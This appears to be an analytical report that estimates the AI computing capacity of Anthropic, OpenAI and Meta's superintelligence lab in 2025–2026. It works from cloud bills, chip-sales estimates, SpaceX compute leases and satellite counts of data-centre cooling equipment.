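Anthropic's filings, as several outlets report them, contain enough totals and growth rates to work out its spending quarter by quarter.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
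| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |

Anthropic's spending in the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, was the year's $7.33 billion minus $4.38 billion for the first nine months, or $2.95 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that this was 329% more than in the same months of 2025, which gives the $4.38 billion.

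Anthropic's spending more than tripled between the first and fourth quarters of 2025. On 31 December its annual rate was about $12.7 billion, between its rates for the fourth quarter and the following one. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, its rate on that day was about $24.5 billion, and Anthropic's was 52% of that. If OpenAI's spending instead rose as fast as its power during the year, its rate was about $27 billion, and Anthropic's was 46% of that. Growth late in the year therefore closes at most about a quarter of the gap.

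#### Cheaper chips

Part of the remaining gap comes from comparing dollars with watts, since Anthropic had 75% of OpenAI's power but only about 68% of its H100e. Anthropic spent 52% as much as OpenAI on that compute, so it must have paid 24% less per H100e, or about $1.22 an hour against OpenAI's $1.60.

This is possible, because Amazon and Google don't pay Nvidia's profit margin on their own chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7, one of Google's recent chips, costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar speed. But Google may keep much of that saving instead of passing it on to customers. If Trainium2 was the only cheaper part of Anthropic's fleet, it would need to have cost about half as much per H100e as OpenAI's chips. If TPUs made up half of the rest of the fleet, a discount of a third on both Trainium2 and TPUs would be enough.

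The one leak about Amazon's prices does not show a discount of that size. Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud division $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, or 61% of its compute expense, according to Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. If Amazon received the same share of the December rate, it was getting about $7.7 billion a year. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium at two Amazon campuses by then. If the whole bill had been for those chips, each H100e would have cost between $1.25 and $1.75 an hour. Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, and no doubt storage and other services, so the price of Trainium was lower, but no breakdown of the bill has leaked to show by how much.

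#### Accounting

Only Anthropic's bill includes the compute behind models sold through other companies' clouds, which makes the puzzle slightly worse. If the bills covered the same kinds of compute, Anthropic's share of the spending would be even lower, unless OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's power also included those chips.

Prepayment is a more plausible explanation, but probably not the right one. Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in cash in 2024, and Where's Your Ed At quotes a report that more than half of it was a one-off payment for access to data centres. That payment was larger than the $2.5 billion of compute spending reported for the year. If it covered chips that Anthropic used in 2025, a count of cash paid in 2025 would miss their cost. But company accounts normally spread a prepayment over the period of use, so the $7.33 billion should already include that cost. The leaked $6.8 billion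 is close to that figure, so neither is likely to omit a large prepayment.

#### A lower estimate for Anthropic

Late growth, less efficient chips and a discount of about a quarter can together reconcile the bill with the power figure, but the discount is the least certain of the three. At OpenAI's price of $1.60, Anthropic's December spending rate would have paid for about 910,000 H100e, and at $1.30 for about 1.1 million. Both figures are within Epoch AI's interval but below its median of 1.19 million.

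Anthropic's cloud bill is a reason to lower OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity from 1.4 GW to between 1.05 and 1.3 GW at those prices, although OpenAI's motives suggest raising it. 22V Research's estimate of 2 GW also looks much too high if it refers to IT power, because the bill would cover that much only if Anthropic rented its chips for about $0.84 per H100e-hour. About 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 fits the evidence from both methods at least as well as 1.19 million does.

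### Spending in 2026

Both labs have greatly increased their spending since then. Anthropic's bill reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI expects its own compute bill for 2026 to reach $50 billion, about three times its 2025 total, according to testimony from its president, Greg Brockman.

Anthropic's $39 billion is an annual rate, while OpenAI's $50 billion is a total for the year, so the two can't be compared directly. If OpenAI's spending triples during the year and adds up to $50 billion, its annual rate in mid-August was about $55 billion, and Anthropic's was 72% of that. The gap is larger in calendar-year totals. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter bill only equals its third-quarter bill, it would spend $28.7 billion in 2026, or 57% of OpenAI's total. With further growth, Anthropic's total will be somewhat higher.

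Anthropic is still catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. Its compute bill has been growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts Anthropic's 2023 bill at $433 million.

It is less clear how much of this growth reflects more compute. Epoch suggests that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple in 2026 if newer chips provide more compute per dollar. That assumption was safe in most earlier years, but in 2026 rental prices rose, and labs that needed chips at short notice paid far more than those that had ordered early.

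Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Hindustan Times (2026) reports, but demand exceeded what it had booked and left it short of chips. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher price, which made up about half of its compute bill. The remaining $4.9 billion or so was less than its entire bill for the previous quarter.

Using a single long-term price in the formula would now greatly overestimate compute. At $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate corresponds to 2.8 to 3.5 million H100e. If the half spent on short-term capacity instead cost $3 to $4.50 an hour, as recent leases suggest, the total falls to roughly 1.9 to 2.5 million.

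### What SpaceX charges

The best public evidence on short-notice prices comes from SpaceX, which in 2026 began renting out chips in its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis. It had to disclose the terms because it was about to sell shares to the public.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The full fee runs from October 2026 to June 2029, with a lower one while SpaceX was still installing capacity, according to Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*. Epoch AI presumes that the GPUs are Blackwells, which would make them about 280,000 H100e. The price is then

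$920 million × 12 ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

or about three times the long-term prices of August 2025. An outsider who saw only the bill, and divided it by those older prices, would credit Google with 790,000 to 970,000 H100e from SpaceX.

The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* reports that Google described the lease as bridge capacity for a surge in demand for its business AI products. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh calculates that Google is paying roughly twice the spot price, the going rate for chips rented without a long commitment. The spot price had risen by about 40% since February. He argues that labs can't simply use the spot market because they need large blocks of chips and security for their models and customers' data, which few sellers can offer at short notice.

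Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, in May 2026, was cheaper. It covered all of Colossus 1 and some GB200s in Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Fortune (2026) puts the total at roughly 325,000 GPUs. Epoch counts about 230,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, mostly Hoppers, with a combined capacity of around 280,000 H100e. If the other 95,000 are all GB200s, they add 240,000 H100e, and the whole lease costs about $3.30 per H100e-hour. Some reports of the deal could lead readers to count only Colossus 1, which would nearly double the apparent price to $6.10.

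The two companies then enlarged the deal several times. By the time of Anthropic's prospectus, the agreements allowed for payments of up to $120.5 billion through 2029. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), the monthly fee rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's total spending rate in the third quarter.

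Anthropic has not disclosed how many chips the larger fee pays for. At $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, it would pay for 2.7 to 3.3 million H100e. That is impossible, because Epoch expects the two Colossus sites to have only about 2.1 million in total by early 2027, and Google leases some of those. The fee would pay for about 1.3 million at the $3.30 rate of Anthropic's first lease, or about 940,000 at Google's $4.50. Even 940,000 is more than half the size of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, though it may still be too high if SpaceX raised its prices again for the later agreements.

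The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and Anthropic may pay far less. It cannot leave one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. After those dates, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could therefore end around late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Most of Anthropic's long-term commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft cannot be cancelled this way.

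An estimate of Anthropic's compute for 31 December 2026 should include the SpaceX chips running by then, but Anthropic might not have them six months later. The arrangement would end by mid-2027, according to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts that circulated online in November. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that the company would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either side had given notice.

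## From chip purchases to Meta's frontier lab

Meta has not disclosed how much power the chips at its frontier lab, MSL, use. MSL's compute also can't be estimated from cloud spending, because most of it comes from Meta itself. Meta publishes its capital expenditure (capex), but that figure also includes land, buildings, ordinary servers and the chips behind its recommender systems. Analysts therefore start by estimating how much computing capacity Nvidia and AMD have sold to Meta, then estimate how much of it is running and how much of that MSL may use.

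For the end of 2025, Epoch AI starts with 2.3 million H100e of purchases and ends with just under 1 million for MSL:

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 1.84 million H100e | 1.42–2.37 million |
| AMD chips owned | 0.46 million H100e | 0.34–0.61 million |
| All chips owned | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Share of them running | 74% | 62–91% |
| Chips running | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31–2.29 million |
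| MSL's share | 52% | 33–81% |
| MSL's part of Meta's chips | 892,000 H100e | 531,000–1.52 million |
| Rented from cloud companies | 91,000 H100e | 0–279,000 |
| MSL's total | 996,000 H100e | 606,000–1.64 million |

(The last two parts add up to 983,000, not 996,000. The model adds them in each random draw and only then takes the median, which needn't equal the sum of the two medians.)

MSL's share is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the total. With the other inputs at their medians, raising the share from 33% to 81% increases the total from about 660,000 to 1.48 million H100e. Varying either the number of chips owned or the share of them running across its own interval only moves the total from a little over 800,000 to about 1.2 million.

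### What Meta bought

Nvidia does not publish how much each customer buys, but it has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate how that half is divided. Bloomberg's analysts put Meta at 9.3% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, less than half as many as Microsoft. Epoch AI uses such figures to put Meta's share at 9.5% of total revenue. Data centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Meta's share of data centre sales was about 11%.

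Epoch raises Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capex than in 2024, which is hard to believe when AI was probably driving the growth in that capex. This adjustment is a judgement call. A rougher Epoch calculation, which starts from Meta's capex and estimates what it could have spent on Nvidia hardware, gives 11% for 2025 as well. Using 11% would lower the estimate of Meta's fleet by roughly 190,000 H100e and of MSL's by 70,000.

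The largest buyers also pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis. Meta therefore gets 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average customer, and Epoch raises its count of Meta's chips by that amount.

In January 2024, Meta said it aimed to have AI compute equivalent to 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. Epoch AI's model estimates that Meta had 603,000 H100e in Nvidia chips by then, and 829,000 with AMD chips included. The larger figure is the one to compare with Meta's target, which covered all its AI compute. Either Meta beat its target by a wide margin, or it converts chips to H100 equivalents differently, or the model's estimate for 2024 is too high. Meta never confirmed whether it reached the target.

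The AMD figure is based on weaker evidence. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips, AMD's main AI product, sold in 2024. Epoch AI treats that as a high estimate and has no comparable one for 2025, so it assumes that Meta bought between 30 and 60% of the relevant AMD chips that year. AMD supplies only a fifth of Meta's capacity, so an error in this assumption would have a limited effect on the total.

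### The wait between sale and use

Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of the capacity Meta had bought by the end of 2025 was not yet running. After the chip maker records a sale, an assembler often has to build the server and ship it, and Meta then has to install it in a building with enough power and cooling. Epoch considers a lag of about three months most likely, with a range of about six weeks to six months.

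The effect of a lag depends on how fast the fleet is growing. If the owned fleet multiplies by *g* each year at a steady rate, and the lag is *L* quarters, then

share running = 1 ÷ *g*^(*L*/4)

Meta's owned fleet grew 2.8-fold in 2025. At that pace, 88% of it would be running if the lag were half a quarter, 77% if it were one quarter and 60% if it were two. (The table's figure is 74% instead of 77% because the model follows estimated quarterly purchases, which weren't perfectly steady.) With the same one-quarter lag, a company whose fleet grew by only 30% a year would have 94% running.

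Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that only 16 million were running if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a one-quarter lag keeps about a fifth of the world's AI capacity out of service.

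Direct evidence on the length of the lag comes mostly from CoreWeave, which tells its investors how quickly it gets new chips working. In May 2025 it said it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it. By the end of the year, its managers said they had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the data centres. Epoch AI therefore shortens its estimate of CoreWeave's lag from one quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year.

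With a five-week lag, Meta would have had about 90% of its chips running in December, and MSL's total would rise to nearly 1.2 million H100e. But Meta may have been slower. CoreWeave's "within weeks" starts when the building is ready, so it leaves out any time that chips spend waiting for a building. CoreWeave also can't afford to let chips sit idle, whereas Meta can. Meta had bought about 590,000 H100e of capacity that it was not yet running. If these were all GB200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, they were worth $7 to $9 billion, only about a tenth of what Meta invested that year. And in an internal memo from 2026, Meta's managers wrote that adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time" (The Straits Times, *Meta to start manufacturing its own AI chip in September, memo shows*, 2026).

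Installation delays sometimes affect the whole industry at once, as when GB200 racks overheated in early 2025. Assuming the usual lag between sale and operation would overstate how many of the chips sold were running in the first half of that year. The problem had probably faded by December. Epoch AI argues that customers who can't install their chips will eventually stop ordering more, so healthy sales today are a sign that earlier purchases were installed. The argument is sensible, but it provides little evidence about the latest quarter's purchases, which account for much of the uncertainty.

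A single average lag can also mislead when purchases are growing quickly, because it misses many of the newest chips that were installed fast. Epoch illustrates this with an extreme case. Suppose a third of all chips start running immediately and the other two-thirds wait a year. If a company's total purchases to date rose from 100 to 280 chips over the past year, about Meta's rate of growth, it would have a third of the 280 running, plus two-thirds of the 100 it owned a year ago, or 160 in all. An analyst who applied the typical wait of one year to every chip would count only 100, and one who used the correct average wait of eight months would count 141.

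Assuming that every chip takes the average time to start running causes a small error within the range of delays that Epoch considers likely. If half of Meta's chips took half a quarter to start running and the rest took two quarters, 74% would be running, compared with 73% if all of them took the average time.

### How much of the fleet MSL can use

Meta's one official hint about how it divides its spending came early in 2025, when it said that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business", which includes the recommender systems, and not to generative AI. The core business also includes capex unrelated to AI, so MSL could still have received half or more of the chips.

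Epoch AI splits Meta's capex into generative AI, AI for the core business, and everything else. Meta's statement was about the last two together. Generative AI's share of the AI spending is therefore

(1 − core business's share of capex) ÷ AI's share of capex

and the result depends heavily on two numbers that Meta has not published:

| Core business's share of capex | AI's share of capex | Generative AI's share of AI capex |
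|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 49% |
| 51% | 70% | 70% |
| 51% | 60% | 82% |
| 70% | 70% | 43% |
| 80% | 70% | 29% |

All five rows are consistent with Meta's statement. Meta also made that statement before the summer of 2025, when it reorganised its AI work and began hiring researchers at very high salaries. The statement covered one year's spending, some of which went into buildings that would not hold chips until later.

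In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said it would use to train frontier models. The cluster made up about 18% of the 562,000 H100e that Meta probably had running, which gives a floor for the share of its compute used for frontier models that year. Meta had earlier announced two other clusters of 24,000 H100s each. If these were separate from the big one, the three together made up 26%. Meta may not have used the whole 100,000-chip cluster for any one model. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, used 32,000 H100s. By the end of 2025 the 100,000 chips were less than 6% of the running fleet, so they are almost no help in estimating the frontier share at that date.

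Analysts guess that around half of Meta's compute goes to its AI lab, now called Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). In mid-2025, commentators on a podcast put the recommender systems at 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs, in what Epoch AI describes as off-hand remarks. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the compute that Meta added in 2025 to MSL, but the lab's share of the whole fleet could be lower. Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e during the year, so the lab would have gained about 580,000. Its share would then have risen from 45% to 48% if it began the year where Epoch assumes, or from 20% to 40% if it began much lower. SemiAnalysis does credit MSL with surprisingly little compute in 2024, though the division didn't yet exist under that name.

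With rented chips included, these guesses put MSL between about 780,000 and 950,000 H100e, a little below Epoch's median. They may leave out some chips that Epoch counts, because SemiAnalysis's model lists "other Meta LLM products" separately from MSL, while Epoch tries to count everything Meta uses for frontier AI, including the chips that run the models for users. Meta can also move older GPUs between uses.

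The case for a much higher share depends on Meta's change of direction. Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and Mark Zuckerberg promised MSL "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". The promise about compute per researcher is easy to keep with a small team. If MSL had half as many researchers as a rival, it would need just over half the rival's compute to have more per researcher. Nobody outside Meta knows whom it counts as a researcher, or whether the promise covers the chips that serve users.

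But Meta also has a financial reason to keep chips on its recommender systems. Its advertising business brought in over $200 billion a year by 2025, and Meta credits better recommendations for much of its recent growth. Moving chips from advertisements to MSL would mean giving up revenue now for models that might pay off later. Epoch's interval of 33 to 80% for MSL's share is wide enough to allow for either a low or a high share, and Epoch calls it "pretty rough". A share somewhat under half seems to fit the published guesses best, but there is a real chance that the late-2025 push had already raised it well above that.

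The same weakness affects estimates of how quickly MSL's compute grew. Epoch AI's median estimates rise fourfold, from 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 996,000 a year later. Part of that increase comes from assuming that MSL's share rose from 45% to 52%. If the share had stayed at 45%, the increase would be about 3.5-fold.

### Chips that Meta rents

Meta signed at least four large cloud contracts in 2025. They were reportedly worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave through 2031, $10 billion with Google over six years, $3 billion with Nebius over five years, and $20 billion with Oracle over an unknown period. If the Oracle contract also runs for six years, the four together average $7 to $8 billion a year.

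Little of this capacity was available by December 2025. CoreWeave's chief executive said its part would come online in 2026, and the company's accounts support this. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, or about a third of the contract's eventual rate.

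Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025. Its median is a spending rate of $1.06 billion a year, at $1.34 per H100e-hour:

$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760) ≈ 90,000 H100e

It assigns all of this to MSL. At the same price, the four contracts at full capacity would supply about 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, so a component that contributed little in 2025 could increase MSL's compute by more than half.

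### Chips that Meta designs

All these totals leave out the chips Meta designs itself, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerators (MTIA). Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI, but they were small. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) reports that the 2024 version used 90 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, and ran only ranking and recommendation models.

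MTIA chips therefore affect MSL mainly indirectly, because each recommendation model that runs on them frees GPUs for other work. They also make the analysts' guesses a little harder to interpret. If MSL has "half of Meta's compute" and that total includes MTIA chips that all run recommendation models, MSL has more than half of the GPUs.

In March 2026 Meta announced four new generations of its own chips, the most powerful of which uses 1,700 watts. One of the four, code-named Iris, was due to enter production in September, which leaves little time to install many before the end of the year. The Straits Times says the aim is to improve the AI behind Facebook and Instagram. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting on an August presentation by Meta, adds that the company expects to need a lot of these chips for inference. If the chips run MSL's models as well as recommendations, a count limited to Nvidia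 and AMD will begin to miss part of the lab's compute.

Some of Meta's AMD chips may become equally specialised. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, relays a report that Meta has ordered a version of the MI400 with a third of the usual memory, suited to recommendation systems. This chip could add as many H100e to Meta's fleet as the standard version if H100e are measured by arithmetic speed, but MSL might have little use for it.

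### Meta's fleet in late 2026

Epoch AI's latest figure for the chips Meta owns is for the end of 2025, because the numbers for the first quarter of 2026 weren't final when Epoch last published an analysis. Meta's disclosures show that its fleet has grown a great deal since then, but don't include its current size.

Meta (2026) reported capex of $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of the $72 billion it spent in all of 2025. Its investment in the quarter exceeded its operating cash flow by $2.1 billion. For the full year it expects capex of $135 to $145 billion, about twice the 2025 total. Doubling capex doesn't necessarily double chip purchases. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, but memory prices have risen steeply, and some of the money goes into buildings for 2027 and later.

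Power figures provide a check on the estimate from chip sales. According to the memo in The Straits Times, Meta added 1 GW in the first half of 2026 and planned to add 2.5 GW in the second, bringing the total to 7 GW. It must have started the year with about 3.5 GW. This covers all of Meta's computing, including the ordinary servers behind its apps. If Meta's AI chips were as efficient as OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips, the 1.72 million H100e running at that time needed about 1.8 GW of IT power. That is about half of the 3.5 GW if the memo gave IT power, or about two-thirds if it gave facility power. Both shares are plausible, so the memo is consistent with the estimate from chip sales. It contains no figure for MSL.

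#### More rented capacity

Meta has also been signing contracts much faster than before. SemiAnalysis's *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) counts more than 5 GW of contracts signed in the first six months of 2026, out of nearly 10 GW since early 2024. Most of Meta's new capacity now comes through other companies.

Some of these gigawatts come from cloud contracts, in which Meta rents the chips. Others come from leases on data centre space, where Meta installs its own chips, and an estimate based on Nvidia's and AMD's sales already includes those chips. Adding the full 5 GW to Meta's owned chips would count some chips twice and include capacity that doesn't exist yet.

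Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that most of Meta's new capacity goes to MSL. MSL's share of the whole fleet would still rise slowly. If the fleet doubled in 2026 and MSL received 70% of the additions, its share would go from 52% to 61%. They also see a 2026 surge in Meta's other AI compute, which includes recommender systems. They think Meta believes it can make its advertising models more than ten times as complex, which would take a lot of chips for both training and inference.

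#### Demand from the Muse models

MSL now has to use more of its compute to serve users. It released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and by October Meta had launched Muse and Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. Meta says 3.64 billion people use its apps each day, so even light use of a Muse model inside those apps could occupy many chips. By the usual definition, those chips still count toward MSL's total, but MSL can't use them to train its next model.

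Meta has not published how MSL divides its compute between research and serving users. Demand from outside the company seems to have been modest at first. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that they tried an updated Muse Spark in July and decided not to move any of SemiAnalysis's work to it.

#### Capacity for sale

On 1 July, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess AI compute. Some investors took this as a sign that Meta had bought too much. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues disagreed and expected Meta to buy even faster, since it could sell whatever MSL didn't need.

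They thought Meta would copy SpaceX and lease out large blocks of chips at high prices, on leases cancellable at 90 days' notice. At their figure of $50 billion a year per gigawatt, a 200 MW lease would bring in $10 billion a year. For GB200s, that works out to about $4.70 per H100e-hour, close to what Google pays SpaceX. They named Anthropic as the most likely customer.

If those 200 MW were all GB200s, the lease would cover about 240,000 H100e. Meta would still own and operate the chips, so its owned and operational compute would stay the same, but the capacity would count towards Anthropic's total. The lease would reduce MSL's compute only if Meta took the chips from MSL rather than from its recommender systems or new deliveries. With a 90-day clause, Meta could also take the chips back within a quarter. Kan and colleagues would see a long lease without such a clause as a sign that Meta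 was losing its resolve to compete at the frontier.

They also reported that Meta was in final talks to run private copies of Claude on its own hardware, at first for its employees. Meta would neither rent those chips to Anthropic nor use them for MSL's models, so an analyst would have to decide which lab, if any, to count them for.

Meta told investors in October that its capacity gives it "the flexibility to allocate resources" among model training, the core business and new products. It did not list selling capacity to outsiders as a use. At the end of November, Rajgopal (2026) still chose Meta for a study of chip accounting, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, because the company does not rent computing power to outsiders.

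## Counting data centres one by one

Outsiders can check a data centre more easily than power disclosures, cloud bills or chip sales, because anyone can buy a photograph of it. The other sources describe a whole company, and outsiders have to take many of the figures on trust. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had used photographs to estimate the capacity of 99 AI data centres, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Adding up the capacity of the sites that a lab is known to use gives a minimum for its compute.

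### From a roof to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, permits or company announcements. It sometimes finds one by accident, as when its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park. From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with fans, a row of diesel generators and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent, and they are sharp enough to show cleared land or a finished roof. To count fans, Epoch buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

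The fans matter because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. The site's power then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get facility power, Epoch multiplies the result by a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

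One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch could check the model's result against another figure, such as a known number of chips, the result was between 77 and 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using the same cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that range is about 360 to 700 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch once got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

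Permits and company statements narrow the range. An air-quality permit lists the backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak load, though less reliably at the largest sites. If a company discloses its chips, the analyst does not need to rely on the fans. Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, said that each building holds about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 2,090 W each, they need about 104 MW, close to the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe reported separately.

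Usually nobody discloses which chips a data centre holds. Epoch then assumes that it holds whatever its owner was buying a quarter earlier, so its data-centre estimates use its estimates of chip sales. Epoch's figures for Amazon's chips, in turn, draw partly on its study of Amazon's sites. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch uses only the parts of its chip-ownership estimates that don't draw on the sites.

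The opening date is often the least reliable part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts work 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Companies add to the uncertainty by using "operational" both for a building that draws power and for one whose chips are ready to work.

Even at a well-documented site, an estimate of running capacity can be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, listed four of Abilene's eight buildings as running because they looked finished. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch now thinks the other two started in late May.

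### Project Rainier in Indiana

The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest part of Project Rainier, is the most useful single site for estimating a lab's total compute. Its buildings draw in outside air and have no cooling units visible to satellites, so the fan method doesn't work there. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on filings, Amazon's statements, and the state of the roofs and generators.

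| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Compute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e | Roofs complete for over five months |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e | Roofs complete for over seven months, generators in place |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e | Time that earlier buildings took |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | Estimated roof date plus nine months |

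Each of the first 16 buildings has about 57 MW. For the end of 2025, the calculation is

11 × 56.9 MW ≈ 626 MW

626 MW ÷ 871 W ≈ 719,000 Trainium2 chips

719,000 × 0.656 H100e ≈ 470,000 H100e

The head of Amazon's cloud division said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the chips were running in Indiana. The same arithmetic gives a similar figure of 457,000 for seven buildings. No similar statement confirms the four buildings that Epoch added in December. If none of those four was ready by New Year, Anthropic had between 300,000 and 330,000 H100e in Indiana.

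The October 2026 figure is less certain. Epoch's latest image of the site dates from 3 June, when the two newest buildings had roofs but builders were still installing the generators and cooling equipment around them. Epoch assumed that the roofs were finished in late January, then added its usual five months and another four for the unfinished work. It also assigns these two buildings 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 754 for Trainium2. Epoch uses about the same ratio as the 1,040 for the later Trainium3 in the next group of buildings, so it evidently assumes that these two will have Trainium3 as well. The next group should bring the campus to 1,925 MW in March 2028.

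Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, so Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the site's only user or by far its largest. The site's 470,000 H100e are therefore a lower bound on Anthropic's total at the end of 2025, and this bound doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. It is 40% of Epoch's median estimate for the whole fleet and well below the 840,000 H100e at the bottom of Epoch's interval.

Other sites raise the minimum estimate, but they are less certain. An Amazon campus in Mississippi has 214,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* marks Anthropic's use of it as speculative. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, adds a location in Pennsylvania and reports that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips by late October 2025. If so, about half of them were outside Indiana. But Anthropic didn't announce the million-chip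 figure until April 2026, so the October report may have been premature.

By November 2026 the floor had more than doubled. Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Lake Mariner and New Carlisle together have 1.11 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic's entire fleet a year earlier. This total excludes Mississippi and all the compute Anthropic leases from SpaceX.

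### The other large campuses

The table gives IT power for the main site or sites of each company, with Epoch AI's latest figures as of early December 2026.

| Site | User | End of 2025 | Latest | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 626 MW | 1,037 MW (818,000 H100e) | 1,925 MW in March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 206 MW | 824 MW (1,019,000 H100e) | Complete |
| Prometheus | Meta | 76 to 368 MW | 676 MW (770,000 H100e) | 1,022 MW in July 2028 |
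| Hyperion | Meta | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW in January 2028 |

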